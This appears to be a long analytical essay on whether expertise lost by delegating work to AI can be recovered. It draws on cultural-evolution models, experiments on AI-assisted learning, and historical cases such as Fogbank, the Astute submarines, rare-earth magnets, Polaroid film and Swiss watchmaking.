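Vaesen and three co-authors (2016) rejected population size as an explanation of the archaeological record. They argued that Henrich's result depends on learners finding and copying the best practitioner. In their simulations, the link between population and skill disappeared when people copied only their parents, copied someone at random or followed the majority. They also cited field studies that found no significant relation between population size and tool complexity.

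In *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, Henrich, Boyd and colleagues replied that the assumption worked against Henrich's conclusion, because learners who were worse at finding the best practitioner would lose skill more easily. Henrich had also modelled learners who copy the best practitioner only a fraction *p* of the time and otherwise copy their parents. This multiplies the change in skill by *p*, so gains and losses are slower, but the required number of learners stays the same. However, his equation implies that learners who copy their parents lose no skill on average. If they do lose some, the required number would be higher.

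Henrich and colleagues answered that what matters in the field studies is how many people share knowledge, and that a census of one group misses what its members learn from their neighbours. In *Reply to Henrich et al*, Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) then clarified that they disputed the use of population size to explain particular changes in the archaeological record, not its relevance altogether. Derex and Mesoudi describe the field evidence as mixed, partly because contact between groups is hard to measure.

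Laboratory experiments therefore give the mechanism reasonable support, but its role in Tasmania remains unproven. The point about shared knowledge applies directly to firms. A few insurers that exchange staff and discuss difficult cases could maintain more skill than twelve that guard their methods, which may maintain no more than a single firm would. A modern trade also has textbooks, examinations and recordings, which should reduce the loss in copying and allow it to survive with fewer learners than a craft taught only by example.

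### Why a team may be unable to write down what it does

Henrich's learners copy individuals, but much of what a firm can do depends on people working together. Cohen and Bacdayan (1994), in *Organizational Routines Are Stored as Procedural Memory*, studied how pairs of people develop a routine by having them play a card game in which the goal was to move a particular card to a target position. The two players were allowed different moves and could not see each other's hands, so each had to learn to respond to what the other did.

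With practice, the pairs became faster and more reliable, and they settled into repeated sequences of moves. They slowed down when the researchers changed the task or made them wait before playing again. Some pairs kept using a familiar sequence on hands where a different one would have been quicker.

Cohen and Bacdayan took this pattern as evidence that each player stored their part of the routine in procedural memory, the kind of memory people use to ride a bicycle. Procedural memory is fairly automatic and hard to put into words. Patients with severe amnesia can learn new skills through practice without remembering that they practised, which suggests that procedural memory is separate from memory for facts and events.

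If this is right, an insurer that asks its underwriters to document their weekly meeting before it delegates to AI will get an incomplete account. Each underwriter knows how to respond when a colleague hesitates over a quote, but may never have noticed doing so.

The finding is more encouraging about returning to human-run work within a few years. Procedural memory tends to fade more slowly than memory for facts, so a team that came back together might recover more of its routine than one would expect from its written records. The experiment supports this only weakly, because it tested routines that pairs of people used in a simple game.

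### What people learn when AI helps them

If beginners who use AI learn less, AI could reduce the number of skilled people even if no firm closes. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested this with 52 programmers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. Half could use an AI chat assistant that would write a complete solution on request. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two programming tasks and then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

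The AI users scored lower by 4.15 points out of 27, or 0.74 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a typical AI user did worse than about 77 percent of the people who worked without AI. The paper gives the gap as 17 percent, although 4.15 points is about 15 percent of 27. A summary by Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, gives average scores of 50 percent with AI and 67 percent without. The AI users were not significantly faster.

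The largest difference was in debugging, or finding and fixing errors in code. The programmers without AI had made more errors during the tasks and had to fix them on their own, which probably taught them how to debug. People need the same skill to check code written by AI.

From screen recordings, Shen and Tamkin sorted 24 of the AI users by how they had used the assistant.

| How they used the AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
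|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39 percent |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35 percent |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24 percent |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65 percent |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68 percent |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86 percent |

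Programmers who asked the AI only about concepts scored far higher than those who delegated everything to it, and took just two and a half minutes longer. But the groups were tiny and people chose their own way of using the AI, so the higher scores may reflect the programmers' curiosity rather than a better method. If the result held more generally, firms could keep most of the speed of delegation and still train successors. However, a firm under pressure to cut costs might not accept even a small delay whose benefit comes years later.

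Shen and Tamkin also had trouble getting people to work without AI. In their first pilot study, 35 percent of the participants who were supposed to work unaided used AI anyway. In the second, about 25 percent did so despite stricter instructions. An employer who asks junior staff to practise unaided may have the same difficulty.

Other trials have found smaller effects, and some have found benefits. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) summarises several of them. Fan and colleagues (2025) gave some of 117 participants ChatGPT while they wrote essays. Those participants' essays improved, but the study detected no difference in how much they learned. In trials with a total of 1,222 participants, AI improved immediate performance but lowered it by about 0.42 standard deviations once people worked alone. The harm occurred mainly among those who had asked for solutions rather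 than hints.

Contractor and Reyes (2026) found the opposite average effect among 211 people who took supervised tests. Access to an AI assistant raised their later unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained after a week. Those who had asked the assistant to explain concepts gained the most, while those who had used it to generate text lost their gains when they no longer had it.

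This result supports the earlier suggestion that AI could help people relearn a skill after its human practitioners had gone. But it shows only that people can learn from an AI system that explains things well, not whether they could recover tacit knowledge that nobody had recorded. People can also get results with AI without learning how to achieve them. Shen and Tamkin cite research by Wiles and colleagues in which non-technical consultants could carry out data science tasks with AI, but not once they no longer had it.

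Whether AI helps or harms learning seems to depend mainly on whether people use it to understand a task or to avoid it. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, some programmers spent minutes thinking about what to ask the assistant. Shen and Tamkin expect greater skill losses with AI agents, which can carry out a task with far less involvement from the user. Current tools could therefore be more harmful to learning than the assistant in the trial.

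### From a week to a working life

The AI trials measured what people learned in sessions of about an hour and, in one case, what they retained a week later. The participants were mostly learning something new, unlike an underwriter with twenty years of experience who stops practising. A study of doctors who perform colonoscopies comes closer to the underwriter's situation than any of these trials.

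Small differences in skill after an hour could either disappear or accumulate over decades. Suppose that each cohort of junior underwriters ends up 15 percent less capable than the people who trained it. The fifth cohort would have 44 percent of the original skill. If the juniors caught up within a year, there would be no lasting loss. Shen and Tamkin's result is compatible with both outcomes, because nobody tested their participants again or asked them to teach anyone.

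The experiments on group size come closer to representing generations, but compress them into rounds or turns lasting minutes. In Derex's experiment, the same students played all 15 rounds, so no beginner replaced an experienced player who retired. The groups also had no customers or wages, and did not go out of business if they performed badly.

To build some of these features into an experiment, researchers could close the groups with the highest costs, compare the remaining groups with a set that had all switched to AI, and then ask both sets to return to unaided work. Together with Battu's proposed test, in which teams reach the same level of AI use after different histories, this would help distinguish the effects of closures from those of lost practice. Such an experiment might last a few months, much less than the roughly thirty years it takes a generation of underwriters to retire.

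## Capabilities lost when governments stopped production

Governments have at times stopped making something, let the staff leave, and wanted it again ten or twenty years later. These cases involve a complete halt in production, whereas the statistical studies followed producers that kept working. They also span much longer periods than the experiments on AI users, which measured skill over a week at most. The warhead material Fogbank is a well-documented example.

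### Fogbank

The US Navy carries the W76 warhead on its Trident II submarine missiles. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains American nuclear weapons, was starting a programme to extend the warhead's life by 20 to 30 years, and it needed a new supply of a material called Fogbank. The nature of Fogbank is secret, but much of its production history is public because the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, investigated the programme.

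According to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), NNSA no longer knew how to make Fogbank. The weapons plants had last made it in the 1980s and had kept few records of how they did so. Almost all the staff with production expertise had retired or left. The production facilities had closed in the 1990s, and all had been demolished except a pilot plant that could make small quantities for tests.

NNSA recognised the problem at the start. It planned to build a new facility at its Y-12 plant in Tennessee early enough to leave two years for relearning the process. Staff would practise in the pilot plant during construction, and NNSA would also develop a substitute material that was easier to make.

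NNSA carried out none of these properly. The new facility was due to open in March 2005 but opened about a year late, which halved the time for relearning. The schedule had no allowance for delays, and the contractor underestimated how long it would take to train and certify staff. NNSA and the contractor also disagreed about which safety rules applied, and the manager of the W76 programme had no authority to settle the dispute. Work at the pilot plant began in 2000, stopped in 2003 when NNSA moved the money to other warheads, and resumed in 2004. Staff learned from it that certain techniques strongly affected the quality of the product, but they did less of this work than planned.

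NNSA considered the substitute material in 2000 but dropped the idea, partly because the Navy preferred a material that had been proven in nuclear tests, and partly because NNSA was confident that it could make Fogbank again, having made it before. Yet in a review of an earlier warhead programme, NNSA had already warned that the assumption "we did it before so we can do it again" is often wrong.

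In March 2007, six months before the first refurbished warhead was due, NNSA found problems in its final batches of Fogbank. It launched an emergency effort called "Code Blue", which gave the material priority at the design laboratories and production plants, and finally began developing the substitute. NNSA completed the first warhead in September 2008, a year late, and in the meantime the Navy had to replace ageing parts in its existing warheads.

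GAO puts the cost overrun at $69 million. Solving the production problems cost $22 million and the substitute cost $23 million. The other $24 million kept the Pantex plant in Texas, which assembles the warheads, on standby for a year, including the cost of maintaining its technicians' skills while they had no refurbished warheads to assemble.

The $69 million covers only the costs added by the delay and the failed batches. The full cost of re-creating Fogbank was higher, because it also included the planned cost of the new facility and of the work at the pilot plant. That full cost was still small compared with the cost of the whole W76 refurbishment, which NNSA estimated in 2009 at about $3.1 billion, although GAO criticised the inconsistent way NNSA calculated such totals.

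### Lost expertise or poor management?

People drew opposite lessons from the delay, often in line with what they wanted for the future of nuclear weapons. In the *Los Angeles Times*, Ralph Vartabedian treated it as confirmation that expertise was being lost as Cold War scientists retired. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation replied in *NNSA gets away with producing shoddy work…and even lying to the public* (2009) that GAO's findings showed terrible management, which should not be mistaken for an erosion of expertise. The dispute mattered because advocates of a new generation of warheads had used the loss of Fogbank to argue that refurbishing old ones would not work in the long run, according to *Curating the Stockpile*, a comment by the campaign group Nuclear Watch New Mexico.

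In a list of questions and answers that a blog post reproduced in full (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK*, 2009), NNSA, which had its own reasons to play down the loss, denied ever having lost the knowledge. It said it had faced the difficulties of any new production line for a complex material, and that retirements had only complicated the task. But that same year Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the W76, published an article about the recovery titled "Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained". Nuclear Watch New Mexico took that article as proof that the recovery had needed only some emphasis on restarting production.

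The dates help to distinguish between the two explanations. NNSA's planners had expected relearning to take two years. The new facility opened around spring 2006, and NNSA later announced that it had been making Fogbank successfully since spring 2008. Relearning therefore took about as long as expected, and GAO points out that the one-year delay in finishing the first warhead matches the one-year delay in opening the facility.

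Poor management therefore seems to account for most of the delay, but NNSA would have needed the two years of relearning, and the pilot work before them, even if everything had gone to plan. An experienced team would also have taken some time to start up a new plant, though nobody has published an estimate of how much. That team would presumably have been faster, because it would already have known which techniques affected quality.

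The two explanations also overlap, because lost practice caused some of the bad management. Y-12 had not built a new manufacturing facility for 30 years, and GAO thought this lack of recent experience with construction and safety rules made problems more likely. NNSA's early confidence that it could make Fogbank is another example. An organization that has lost a skill may misjudge how much of it is gone and plan too little time to recover it.

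### Records, veterans and salvage

Fogbank was an unusually bad case because so little of the process was on paper. By contrast, staff at the Rocky Flats plant in Colorado, which made thousands of plutonium pits, the cores of nuclear weapons, documented every process in detail before it closed. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) reports that these records still inform its decisions. Los Alamos also had people who remembered the work. According to the laboratory, one Rocky Flats veteran, who had stayed until the gates closed in 2005, joined its senior leadership in 2018 and called his experience of making pits at Rocky Flats "key". He retired three years later. These accounts come from the laboratory itself and don't show whether the records would have been enough without people who could interpret them.

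Other plants tried to record what their experts knew before those experts left. Route Fifty's *Kansas City nuclear facility captures expert know-how* (2004) describes a plant that made 40 lines of weapon components. A third of its workers were 50 or older, and some of their skills had taken five to ten years to learn on the job. The plant's engineers recorded how experts carried out a process, including the nuances.

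The government can sometimes manage without the lost capability. While the Fogbank work was under way, NNSA was refurbishing the B61 bomb, which needed a material that nobody made any longer. NNSA planned to reuse the existing material, found that it failed under certain conditions, and spent $11 million on an alternative that it could not produce to the required standard. Then the military dropped a requirement dating from the 1960s, which made the old material acceptable. NNSA took enough of it from bombs it was dismantling, partly because the number of B61s due for refurbishment had been cut by about two thirds.

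NNSA completed the B61 programme on schedule by using up part of a finite stock of the material, but it never recovered the ability to make more. Human underwriting leaves no comparable stock, because an underwriter who retires in 2030 cannot leave behind judgements about voyages in 2050.

### Why weapons design depends on practice

Fourteen years before GAO's investigation, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that a long pause could erode the ability to make nuclear weapons at all. They distinguish explicit knowledge, which can be written down and survives as long as the documents do, from tacit knowledge, which passes from person to person and can disappear if one generation of practitioners has no successors. The article, which also appears in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996), gives three kinds of evidence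 for their argument.

The first is the history of the wartime project to build the atomic bomb. By 1943 the physicists understood the basic idea, and some expected the rest to be easy. Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the new laboratory at Los Alamos because there would be too little to do. The first plan for the laboratory was for 43 people, including secretaries. Less than three years later the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000. In an article for The Independent, MacKenzie and Spinardi explain that many of these people worked on engineering tasks the physicists had underestimated.

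The second kind of evidence comes from interviews with nearly fifty current and retired members of weapons laboratories. They had the world's fastest computers and programs of up to a million lines, but said the programs only approximated reality, so designers needed judgement to know when to trust them. A new designer took five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully, and one interviewee estimated that the United States had only about fifty good designers in the late 1980s. Another had tried to write a secret textbook of what designers knew, but gave up. Judgement was also partly collective, because senior designers reviewed every proposal before any design went into production.

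The same was true on the factory floor, where written specifications were never complete enough to guarantee an identical product and workers learned to fill the gaps. This helps explain NNSA's trouble with Fogbank. Better records would have helped, but the people who wrote them would not have known everything that mattered.

Some of this testimony was self-interested, as MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge. The laboratories were resisting a ban on nuclear tests, and an elite group has a motive to say that nobody else could do its job. The designers also worked on sophisticated weapons, which leave less room for error than simple ones.

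MacKenzie and Spinardi therefore turn to a third kind of evidence, the spread of nuclear weapons to other countries. If documents were enough, a country with the materials and a good description of a bomb could build one without much difficulty. The Soviet and British programmes both began by trying to reproduce an American design, and the Soviet Union had a detailed description from the spy Klaus Fuchs. But they find that both programmes looked more like reinvention than copying. Every well-documented programme took several years and a design team of at least several hundred people.

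### What "uninvention" means

MacKenzie and Spinardi define uninvention in a limited way. They suppose that all design and production of nuclear weapons stopped for a long time, say two generations. The documents and perhaps some old weapons would remain, but nobody would have the tacit knowledge. A state could still make nuclear weapons, but it would have to work out much of the process again, and this would not necessarily be easier than the first time.

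The state also could not be sure that it had recovered the original skill. Modern archaeologists, for example, have taught themselves to make prehistoric stone tools long after the craft died out in industrial societies, but nobody can fully check whether they work the stone as the original toolmakers did. In the terms used for the insurers, uninvention is an extinction after which re-creation is still possible.

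Weapons designers might also fail to notice that their skill was fading. When the United States suspended nuclear tests for three years from 1958, some senior staff left and the rest came to rely more on computer programs. One interviewee recalled that "young folks really believe them if the old timers have left". After testing resumed, one test showed that the laboratories had badly underestimated how weapons deteriorate with age. Similarly, an insurer might become more confident in its AI system because the underwriters who used to doubt it have retired.

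The usual objection is that nobody can undo a discovery. A group of prominent American scholars compared nuclear weapons to fire, which people could hardly forget how to make. MacKenzie and Spinardi partly agree, and give three reasons not to exaggerate their own argument. A state building the weapons later would know that it was possible, which the first inventors did not. It could draw on related skills in civilian nuclear power and conventional arms. It might also settle for a cruder weapon that required less expertise than the ones past programmes had aimed for.

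The first two reasons also apply to ship insurance. People reviving human underwriting would know that it had once worked, and they could borrow skills from brokers, marine engineers and other branches of insurance. The third is less encouraging, because a crude version of human underwriting might not foresee the rare disasters that had made people want to revive it.

States can also act to prevent the loss. After the United States stopped nuclear testing again in 1992, the laboratories turned to simulations. Gusterson (2005) describes their efforts to train new designers to look after weapons they could not test. He also reports that the work had become so nervous that replacing one glue with another in an old weapon could alarm the design team. Such training preserves the profession, but it is unclear whether the new designers' judgement is as good as that of people who had seen their own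 predictions fail.

Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats a nuclear arsenal as a large system of materials, competencies, meanings and institutions. He argues that making disarmament as irreversible as possible means unravelling the whole system, and that the erosion of tacit knowledge is one part of this. A state that let its designers retire but kept its institutions and its belief in nuclear weapons would therefore have lost less than the tacit-knowledge argument alone suggests. In ship insurance, the equivalent of those surviving institutions and beliefs would be customers and regulators who still regarded human judgement as the normal way to price a voyage.

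No nuclear power has abandoned design for two generations, so the full claim remains untested. Fogbank is a partial test, because production stopped for about fifteen years and one small plant survived. NNSA could recover the material but had to relearn how to make it, which fits what MacKenzie and Spinardi expected in 1995. The agency's description of the new Fogbank also fits, because "as good as, if not better than" the original leaves open whether the two are the same. The Navy had wanted Fogbank because of its record in nuclear tests, and no such test has confirmed the new batches.

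### The Astute submarines

Britain's loss of submarine expertise was less complete. It designed its Vanguard missile submarines in the 1980s and did not order the next class, the Astute attack submarines, until 1997. By then the shipyard at Barrow-in-Furness had shed most of its workforce, and many experienced designers had left. But the yard remained open and was still finishing the last Vanguard.

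The first Astute entered service in 2010, about five years late, and the first three boats cost over a billion pounds more than planned. In 2003 the government and the builder, BAE Systems, renegotiated the contract and brought in designers and managers from Electric Boat, an American company that builds submarines for the US Navy. Britain could therefore learn from a foreign company that was still building submarines, an option NNSA did not have with Fogbank.

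As with Fogbank, the gap was only one cause of the trouble. The Ministry of Defence had cut its own technical staff and passed responsibility for the design to a contractor with little experience of leading such a project. The yard was also using new design software. Lost skill does not explain the whole delay, although the ministry's shortage of people who could have spotted the problems was also a loss of skill.

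### Which requirements had survived

The table compares the two recoveries by the five requirements of a reversal.

| Requirement | Fogbank in 2000 | Submarines in 1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled people | Almost all had left | Many designers had left, but some shipbuilders remained |
| Working routines | Production had stopped in full-scale plants | Construction continued on one boat, but design had lapsed |
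| Equipment and suppliers | Only a pilot plant remained | The shipyard remained |
| Training of successors | No production work on which to train them | Reduced along with the workforce |
| Paying customer | The US Navy | The Royal Navy |

The Fogbank program had lost more requirements than the Astute program, yet its first product was only a year late, while the first Astute submarine was about five years late. The comparison is rough because Fogbank is a single material and a nuclear submarine is one of the most complicated things anyone builds. NNSA had also allowed seven years from the start, so the one-year delay understates how long the recovery took. Still, the comparison suggests that the size and difficulty of the task matter as much as the number of requirements lost.

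In both cases, a willing customer was the only requirement for production that survived intact. The Navy wanted Fogbank specifically, and the American government kept paying after the first batches failed. The British government added money to the Astute contract when it could have cancelled the submarines. Neither government had to recover its costs from buyers who could choose a cheaper product.

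Government decisions, rather than market competition, caused all of these losses. The US government decided in the early 1990s to end Fogbank production and dismantle the plant, before it had planned the W76 refurbishment. Britain's gap came from its government's decisions about when to order submarines. These cases are evidence that a capability can nearly vanish without competition between firms, and that a determined state can rebuild it. They are weaker evidence about industries lost to competitors, where the customers have usually left before the skilled workers do.

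These cases may also make recovery look easier than it is. Fogbank and the Astute became well known because governments needed them badly enough to keep paying and to investigate what had gone wrong. A capability that a government gave up and never tried to restore would leave no audit report, so we can't tell from these cases how often an attempt would succeed.

NNSA spent $24 million to keep Pantex ready, paying for a year to maintain the skills of technicians whose work had not yet arrived. A state can do this, but a firm under competitive pressure, such as a human-run insurer that loses $20 on every policy, cannot do so for long.

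## Industries lost to competitors, and capabilities that were revived

The United States lost most of its rare-earth magnet industry to cheaper producers abroad. This case therefore matches the claim about AI more closely than Fogbank or the Astute submarines do. The magnets consist of iron, boron and about 30 percent rare-earth metals, mainly neodymium, and are the strongest permanent magnets on the market. Manufacturers use them in headphones, electric cars, wind turbines and guided missiles. They usually account for little of a product's cost, but the product performs much worse without them.

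### How American magnet making moved to China

Magnequench, a General Motors magnet business in Anderson, Indiana, dates from 1986, according to Wikipedia's *Magnequench*. The United States was then the largest producer of rare-earth oxides, the raw material for the magnets. According to The Wire China's *The Magnet Makers*, China took the lead in 1988, and General Motors sold Magnequench in 1995 to a consortium that included two Chinese companies. By 2005, China controlled most of the magnet industry.

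Magnequench's know-how went to China with its new owners. The US-China Business Council's *Magnets Attracted Indiana Engineer to China* describes how an engineer named Spencer spent three years in Tianjin building a sister factory. Partway through, he realised that it was bigger than the company needed, and he later said he had built his "own gallows in a sense". The company moved the Anderson factory to Tianjin, and Anderson lost 300 jobs. *Magnet Consolidation Threatens Both U.S. Jobs and Security*, in the magazine In These Times, describes the later closure of a plant in Valparaiso, Indiana, where 160 people lost their jobs. By then Magnequench had moved nearly all its American production to China, Singapore and Mexico.

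Magnequench did not fail, so this was not selection in the strict sense. Its owners closed plants in one country, expanded in others, and paid an experienced engineer to take the knowledge across, which a bankrupt company would have had no reason to do. Lower costs were one of several pressures. Ye and Burch (2026), in *Restoring American Rare Earth Independence*, also blame Chinese state subsidies and environmental pressure in the United States.

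By 2021, the United States imported nearly all its rare-earth magnets. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Publication of a Report on the Effect of Imports of Neodymium-Iron-Boron* (2023) puts China's share of the American supply of sintered magnets, the main commercial kind, at 75 percent. Only one American company, a newcomer called Noveon, made them, and in small quantities. Making these magnets requires mining the ore, processing it into carbonates, separating the carbonates into oxides, turning the oxides into metal and alloying the metal. Of these steps, the United States did only the mining on a large scale. A new magnet factory would therefore have had to import its metal, probably from China, whose magnets it was competing with.

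Restarting rare-earth production was also risky, because China's dominance allowed it to push prices below what firms in market economies need to survive. Molycorp, which ran the Mountain Pass mine in California, went bankrupt after China raised its export quotas and prices fell.

### The cost of rebuilding

The American government has since taken on much of that risk. OPB's *Rare earths* (2025) describes federal loans of hundreds of millions of dollars and government stakes in mines and start-ups, a departure from the country's usual free-market approach. MP Materials, which now runs the Mountain Pass mine, is one large beneficiary.

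In July 2025 the company formed a partnership with the Pentagon, which guaranteed it at least $110 a kilogram for its main rare-earth product for ten years. If the market price falls to $60, the government pays the other $50, so a low price can no longer ruin the company as it ruined Molycorp. The Pentagon also agreed to buy magnets from a planned factory for ten years.

MP Materials (2026) has chosen Northlake, Texas, for that factory and expects to spend more than $1.25 billion on it. State and local governments are contributing about $200 million in grants and tax relief. The company plans to start commissioning the factory in 2028 and to reach a total capacity of about 10,000 tonnes of magnets a year, which is roughly what the United States imports from China annually, according to finanzen.at's *MP Materials to build new $1.25B magnet plant in Texas* (2026). The article also mentions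 a $1 billion commitment from two banks and a $150 million Pentagon loan for the mine. A smaller MP Materials plant in Fort Worth began producing metal in 2024 and finished magnets in 2025, roughly twenty years after Magnequench gave up its American production.

The rest of the supply chain is returning unevenly. Industrial Info Resources, a market research firm, counts more than $5.8 billion of active and proposed magnet projects in the United States. But it cites a Financial Times report that many American rare-earth developers sell to customers in East Asia, where magnet making is growing much faster. Mines need magnet factories as customers, and the factories need metal, so each has a reason to wait for the other. MP Materials avoids this problem by doing every step itself, which is one reason its plan costs so much.

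This is a costly return under the grades of irreversibility set out earlier, because factories in China, Japan and Germany kept using the process. American firms can hire people who have worked in such factories and compare their own magnets with proven ones. A foreign producer can also build a plant in the United States, as the German company Vacuumschmelze has done in South Carolina with Pentagon support. Nelson and Winter would call this second route replication rather than imitation.

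American laboratories had kept some knowledge too. Ames Laboratory's *Critical Materials Institute manufactures magnets entirely from U.S.-sourced rare earths* describes a project that tested whether anyone could still make such magnets entirely within the country. Idaho National Laboratory refined the oxides, a private company turned them into metal, and Ames made the magnets. The project proved that people in the country could do each step, but not that they could do it at a factory's scale or cost.

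### If no producer had survived anywhere

If every magnet factory in the world had closed in 2005, American carmakers and the Pentagon could not have spent the next twenty years relying on imports. They would have had to redesign their motors or wait, as the Navy waited for Fogbank. Engineers could still have read the patents and cut up old magnets, and the work at Ames suggests that a good laboratory could have made a few new ones. But they would have had nobody with recent factory experience to ask why a batch kept cracking.

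American firms can learn from foreign magnet factories, but those factories also undersell them. If no factories had been left anywhere, a restart would have been easier in one respect. Magnets would have been scarce and expensive, so the first company to make them again would not have needed a guaranteed price.

An attempt to revive human underwriting could face both difficulties at once. After the last human-run insurer closed, anyone starting a new one would have to compete with AI-run insurers selling policies at $80, just as American magnet makers face low-priced competition. But the AI-run insurers would have no human underwriters from whom the new firm could learn.

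A human-run insurer abroad could fill that gap, but its survival is less certain than that of the Asian magnet factories. People in Tianjin took over the magnet making that people in Anderson, Indiana, had lost, but no other people take over the work a firm delegates to AI. If the same AI system is sold everywhere, human-run insurers in every country face the same pressure and survive only where customers, law or custom protect them.

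### Polaroid film without Polaroid's chemicals

The people who revived Polaroid film started with most of the equipment and some of the staff, but without the suppliers. Polaroid stopped making film in June 2008, after digital cameras had taken most of the market for instant photographs. Its last factory for integral film, which develops inside a single sealed sheet, was in Enschede in the Netherlands. According to Cut Out + Keep's *Impossible Project*, the factory held its closing event on a Saturday, and the machines hired to dismantle it were due the following Monday.

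A group that included former Polaroid employees set out to save the factory and named its company the Impossible Project. Make's *The Impossible Project* (2009) carried a statement from the company that it had acquired the complete production equipment and aimed to restart production in 2010. The company also leased the building for ten years. According to Wallpaper's *The rebirth of Polaroid*, it planned to make about 3 million films a year for an artistic market instead of a mass one.

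EMULSIVE's *Squaring the circle* explains that the purchase did not include Polaroid's intellectual property, so the team had to design a new film from scratch. Most of the machines looked more than fifty years old but still ran. Chemistry was the greater obstacle. Hagley's *Impossible Project* notes that Polaroid had closed its own chemical plants before the film factory and had never published the formulas. A count of working factories in early 2008 would therefore have made the capability seem in better condition than it was.

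The first new film went on sale on 22 March 2010, 21 months after production had stopped. Photographs took more than an hour to develop, compared with a few minutes for the original film, and Technologist's *The Impossible Project* describes the image quality as unreliable. The company had prepared customers for this by describing its mission, in Digital Imaging Reporter's *New Chapter in Instant Photography History*, as developing a new product with new characteristics, not rebuilding Polaroid film. It sold more than a million packs in 2015, and in 2017 the group bought Polaroid itself. PetaPixel's *Inside the Only Polaroid Factory in the World* (2026) found the Enschede factory still working, with a few of the original staff.

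For nearly two years, nobody made integral film for Polaroid cameras. Instant photography survived because Fujifilm in Japan still produced its own instant film, though it did not fit Polaroid's cameras. The revival of Polaroid film was therefore the re-creation of a single product within a surviving technology, by people who started only months after the closure.

They also had forgiving customers. Many people still owned cameras that were useless without the film, and a photographer may find a faded or blotchy picture charming. Shipowners would be less patient with underwriters who needed five years to learn how to judge the risk of a ship sinking.

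The chance that someone attempts a restart can drop suddenly, whereas the earlier calculation assumed that it falls by a steady 10 percent a year. In Enschede, much of that chance would have disappeared on one Monday if the dismantling had gone ahead. An old factory can stay recoverable for years, until somebody sells the machines for scrap.

### Mechanical watches return as luxuries

Swiss watchmakers lost their market to quartz watches, which keep time with a battery and a vibrating crystal. Quartz watches are more accurate than mechanical ones and have fewer parts. The Swiss built a prototype in 1962, but Japanese companies were quicker to mass-produce them. Commoncog's *How Swatch Saved the Swiss Watch Industry, But Not From Quartz* reports that Swiss production fell from 96 million watches in 1974 to 45 million in 1983, and employment from 89,000 in 1970 to 33,000 in 1985.

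About 60 percent of the region's watch companies also disappeared, so selection played a more obvious part here than in the magnet industry. In 1983 the historian David Landes wrote that the time of the Swiss master craftsmen had "come and probably gone."

But by 2008 Switzerland had regained 55 percent of the world's watch exports by value, the share it had held before quartz. *Technology Reemergence* (Raffaelli, 2019) attributes the recovery largely to a change in what mechanical watches meant to people. Swiss watchmakers stopped competing on accuracy alone and presented a mechanical watch as a work of craftsmanship and a mark of status. They reminded buyers of their firms' long histories and cultivated enthusiasts and collectors.

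*Mechanisms of Technology Re-Emergence and Identity Change in a Mature Field* (Raffaelli, 2013), the working paper behind the article, traces this change through 700 advertisements that Swiss companies placed in trade journals between 1970 and 2008. The share of advertisements that described the watch as mechanical rose from 8 percent in 1984 to 78 percent in 2006. The share that mentioned the company's founding rose from 5 percent before 1983 to 28 percent from 1990 onwards. The advertisements are good evidence of how companies changed their message, but not good evidence that the message created the demand. A growing number of rich buyers could also explain part of the recovery.

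Raffaelli's figures for 2008 make clear how narrow the recovery was.

| Watches | Number produced | Average export price |
|---|---|---|
| Swiss mechanical | 4.3 million | $2,612 |
| Swiss quartz | 21.8 million | $211 |
| Hong Kong | 425.8 million | $11 |
| China | 550.3 million | $2 |

The world produced about 1.2 billion watches that year, so fewer than four in every thousand were Swiss mechanical ones. These watches brought Swiss watchmakers more than 70 percent of their revenue. The trade would seem nearly extinct if judged by its share of watches produced, but dominant in its industry if judged by value.

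Mechanical watchmaking never died out completely, and quartz technology helped to save it. The Swatch, a cheap plastic quartz watch that a Swiss group launched in 1983, cost 80 percent less to produce than a typical mechanical watch. Its success brought money and confidence back to the industry, which then reinvested in mechanical watches. Donzé's research on the Swatch Group also treats the company's strategy as central to the comeback. This complicates the claim that delegation destroys the alternative, because firms that adopt a new method may have the money to preserve the old one. An insurer that profited from AI could keep a small team of human underwriters for clients who wanted them.

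However, the Swiss revival is weak evidence about work that customers judge only by its results. People who buy a mechanical watch don't need it to keep better time than a cheap one, but a shipowner who buys insurance wants a fair price and a company that pays claims, and gets little pleasure from knowing that a person priced the policy.

Users also go back to older technologies for reasons other than status. Nelson, Anthony and Tripsas (2023), in *If I Could Turn Back Time*, studied the return of the analog synthesizer and argue that earlier research overlooked users' occupational concerns. Similarly, an insurance broker who negotiates terms for shipowners would have less to do if a machine set every price, and might steer clients towards human underwriters.

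### Why small brewers came back

In 1983 the United States had 43 brewing firms, and experts cited beer as a typical industry in which only large companies could compete. By mid-2000 it had more than 1,400 breweries. George (2002) reports that almost all the newcomers were microbreweries, small firms devoted to craftsmanship and taste. *Why the Microbrewery Movement?* (Carroll and Swaminathan, 2000) argues that small brewers multiplied partly because the large ones had become so dominant.

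Their explanation uses resource partitioning, the theory that concentration at the centre of a market opens niches at its edge. Imagine beer drinkers on a scale from 0 to 100, according to how strong a flavour they like, with most of them near the middle. Three large brewers serve the ranges 20 to 60, 30 to 70 and 40 to 80. They compete hardest in the middle, where the volume of sales keeps costs low. Suppose the brewer serving 30 to 70 wins and the other two close. Drinkers between 20 and 30, and between 70 and 80, now have no brewer. The winner could make beers for them, but the extra cost may not be worthwhile for so few customers, though a small firm can make a living from serving them.

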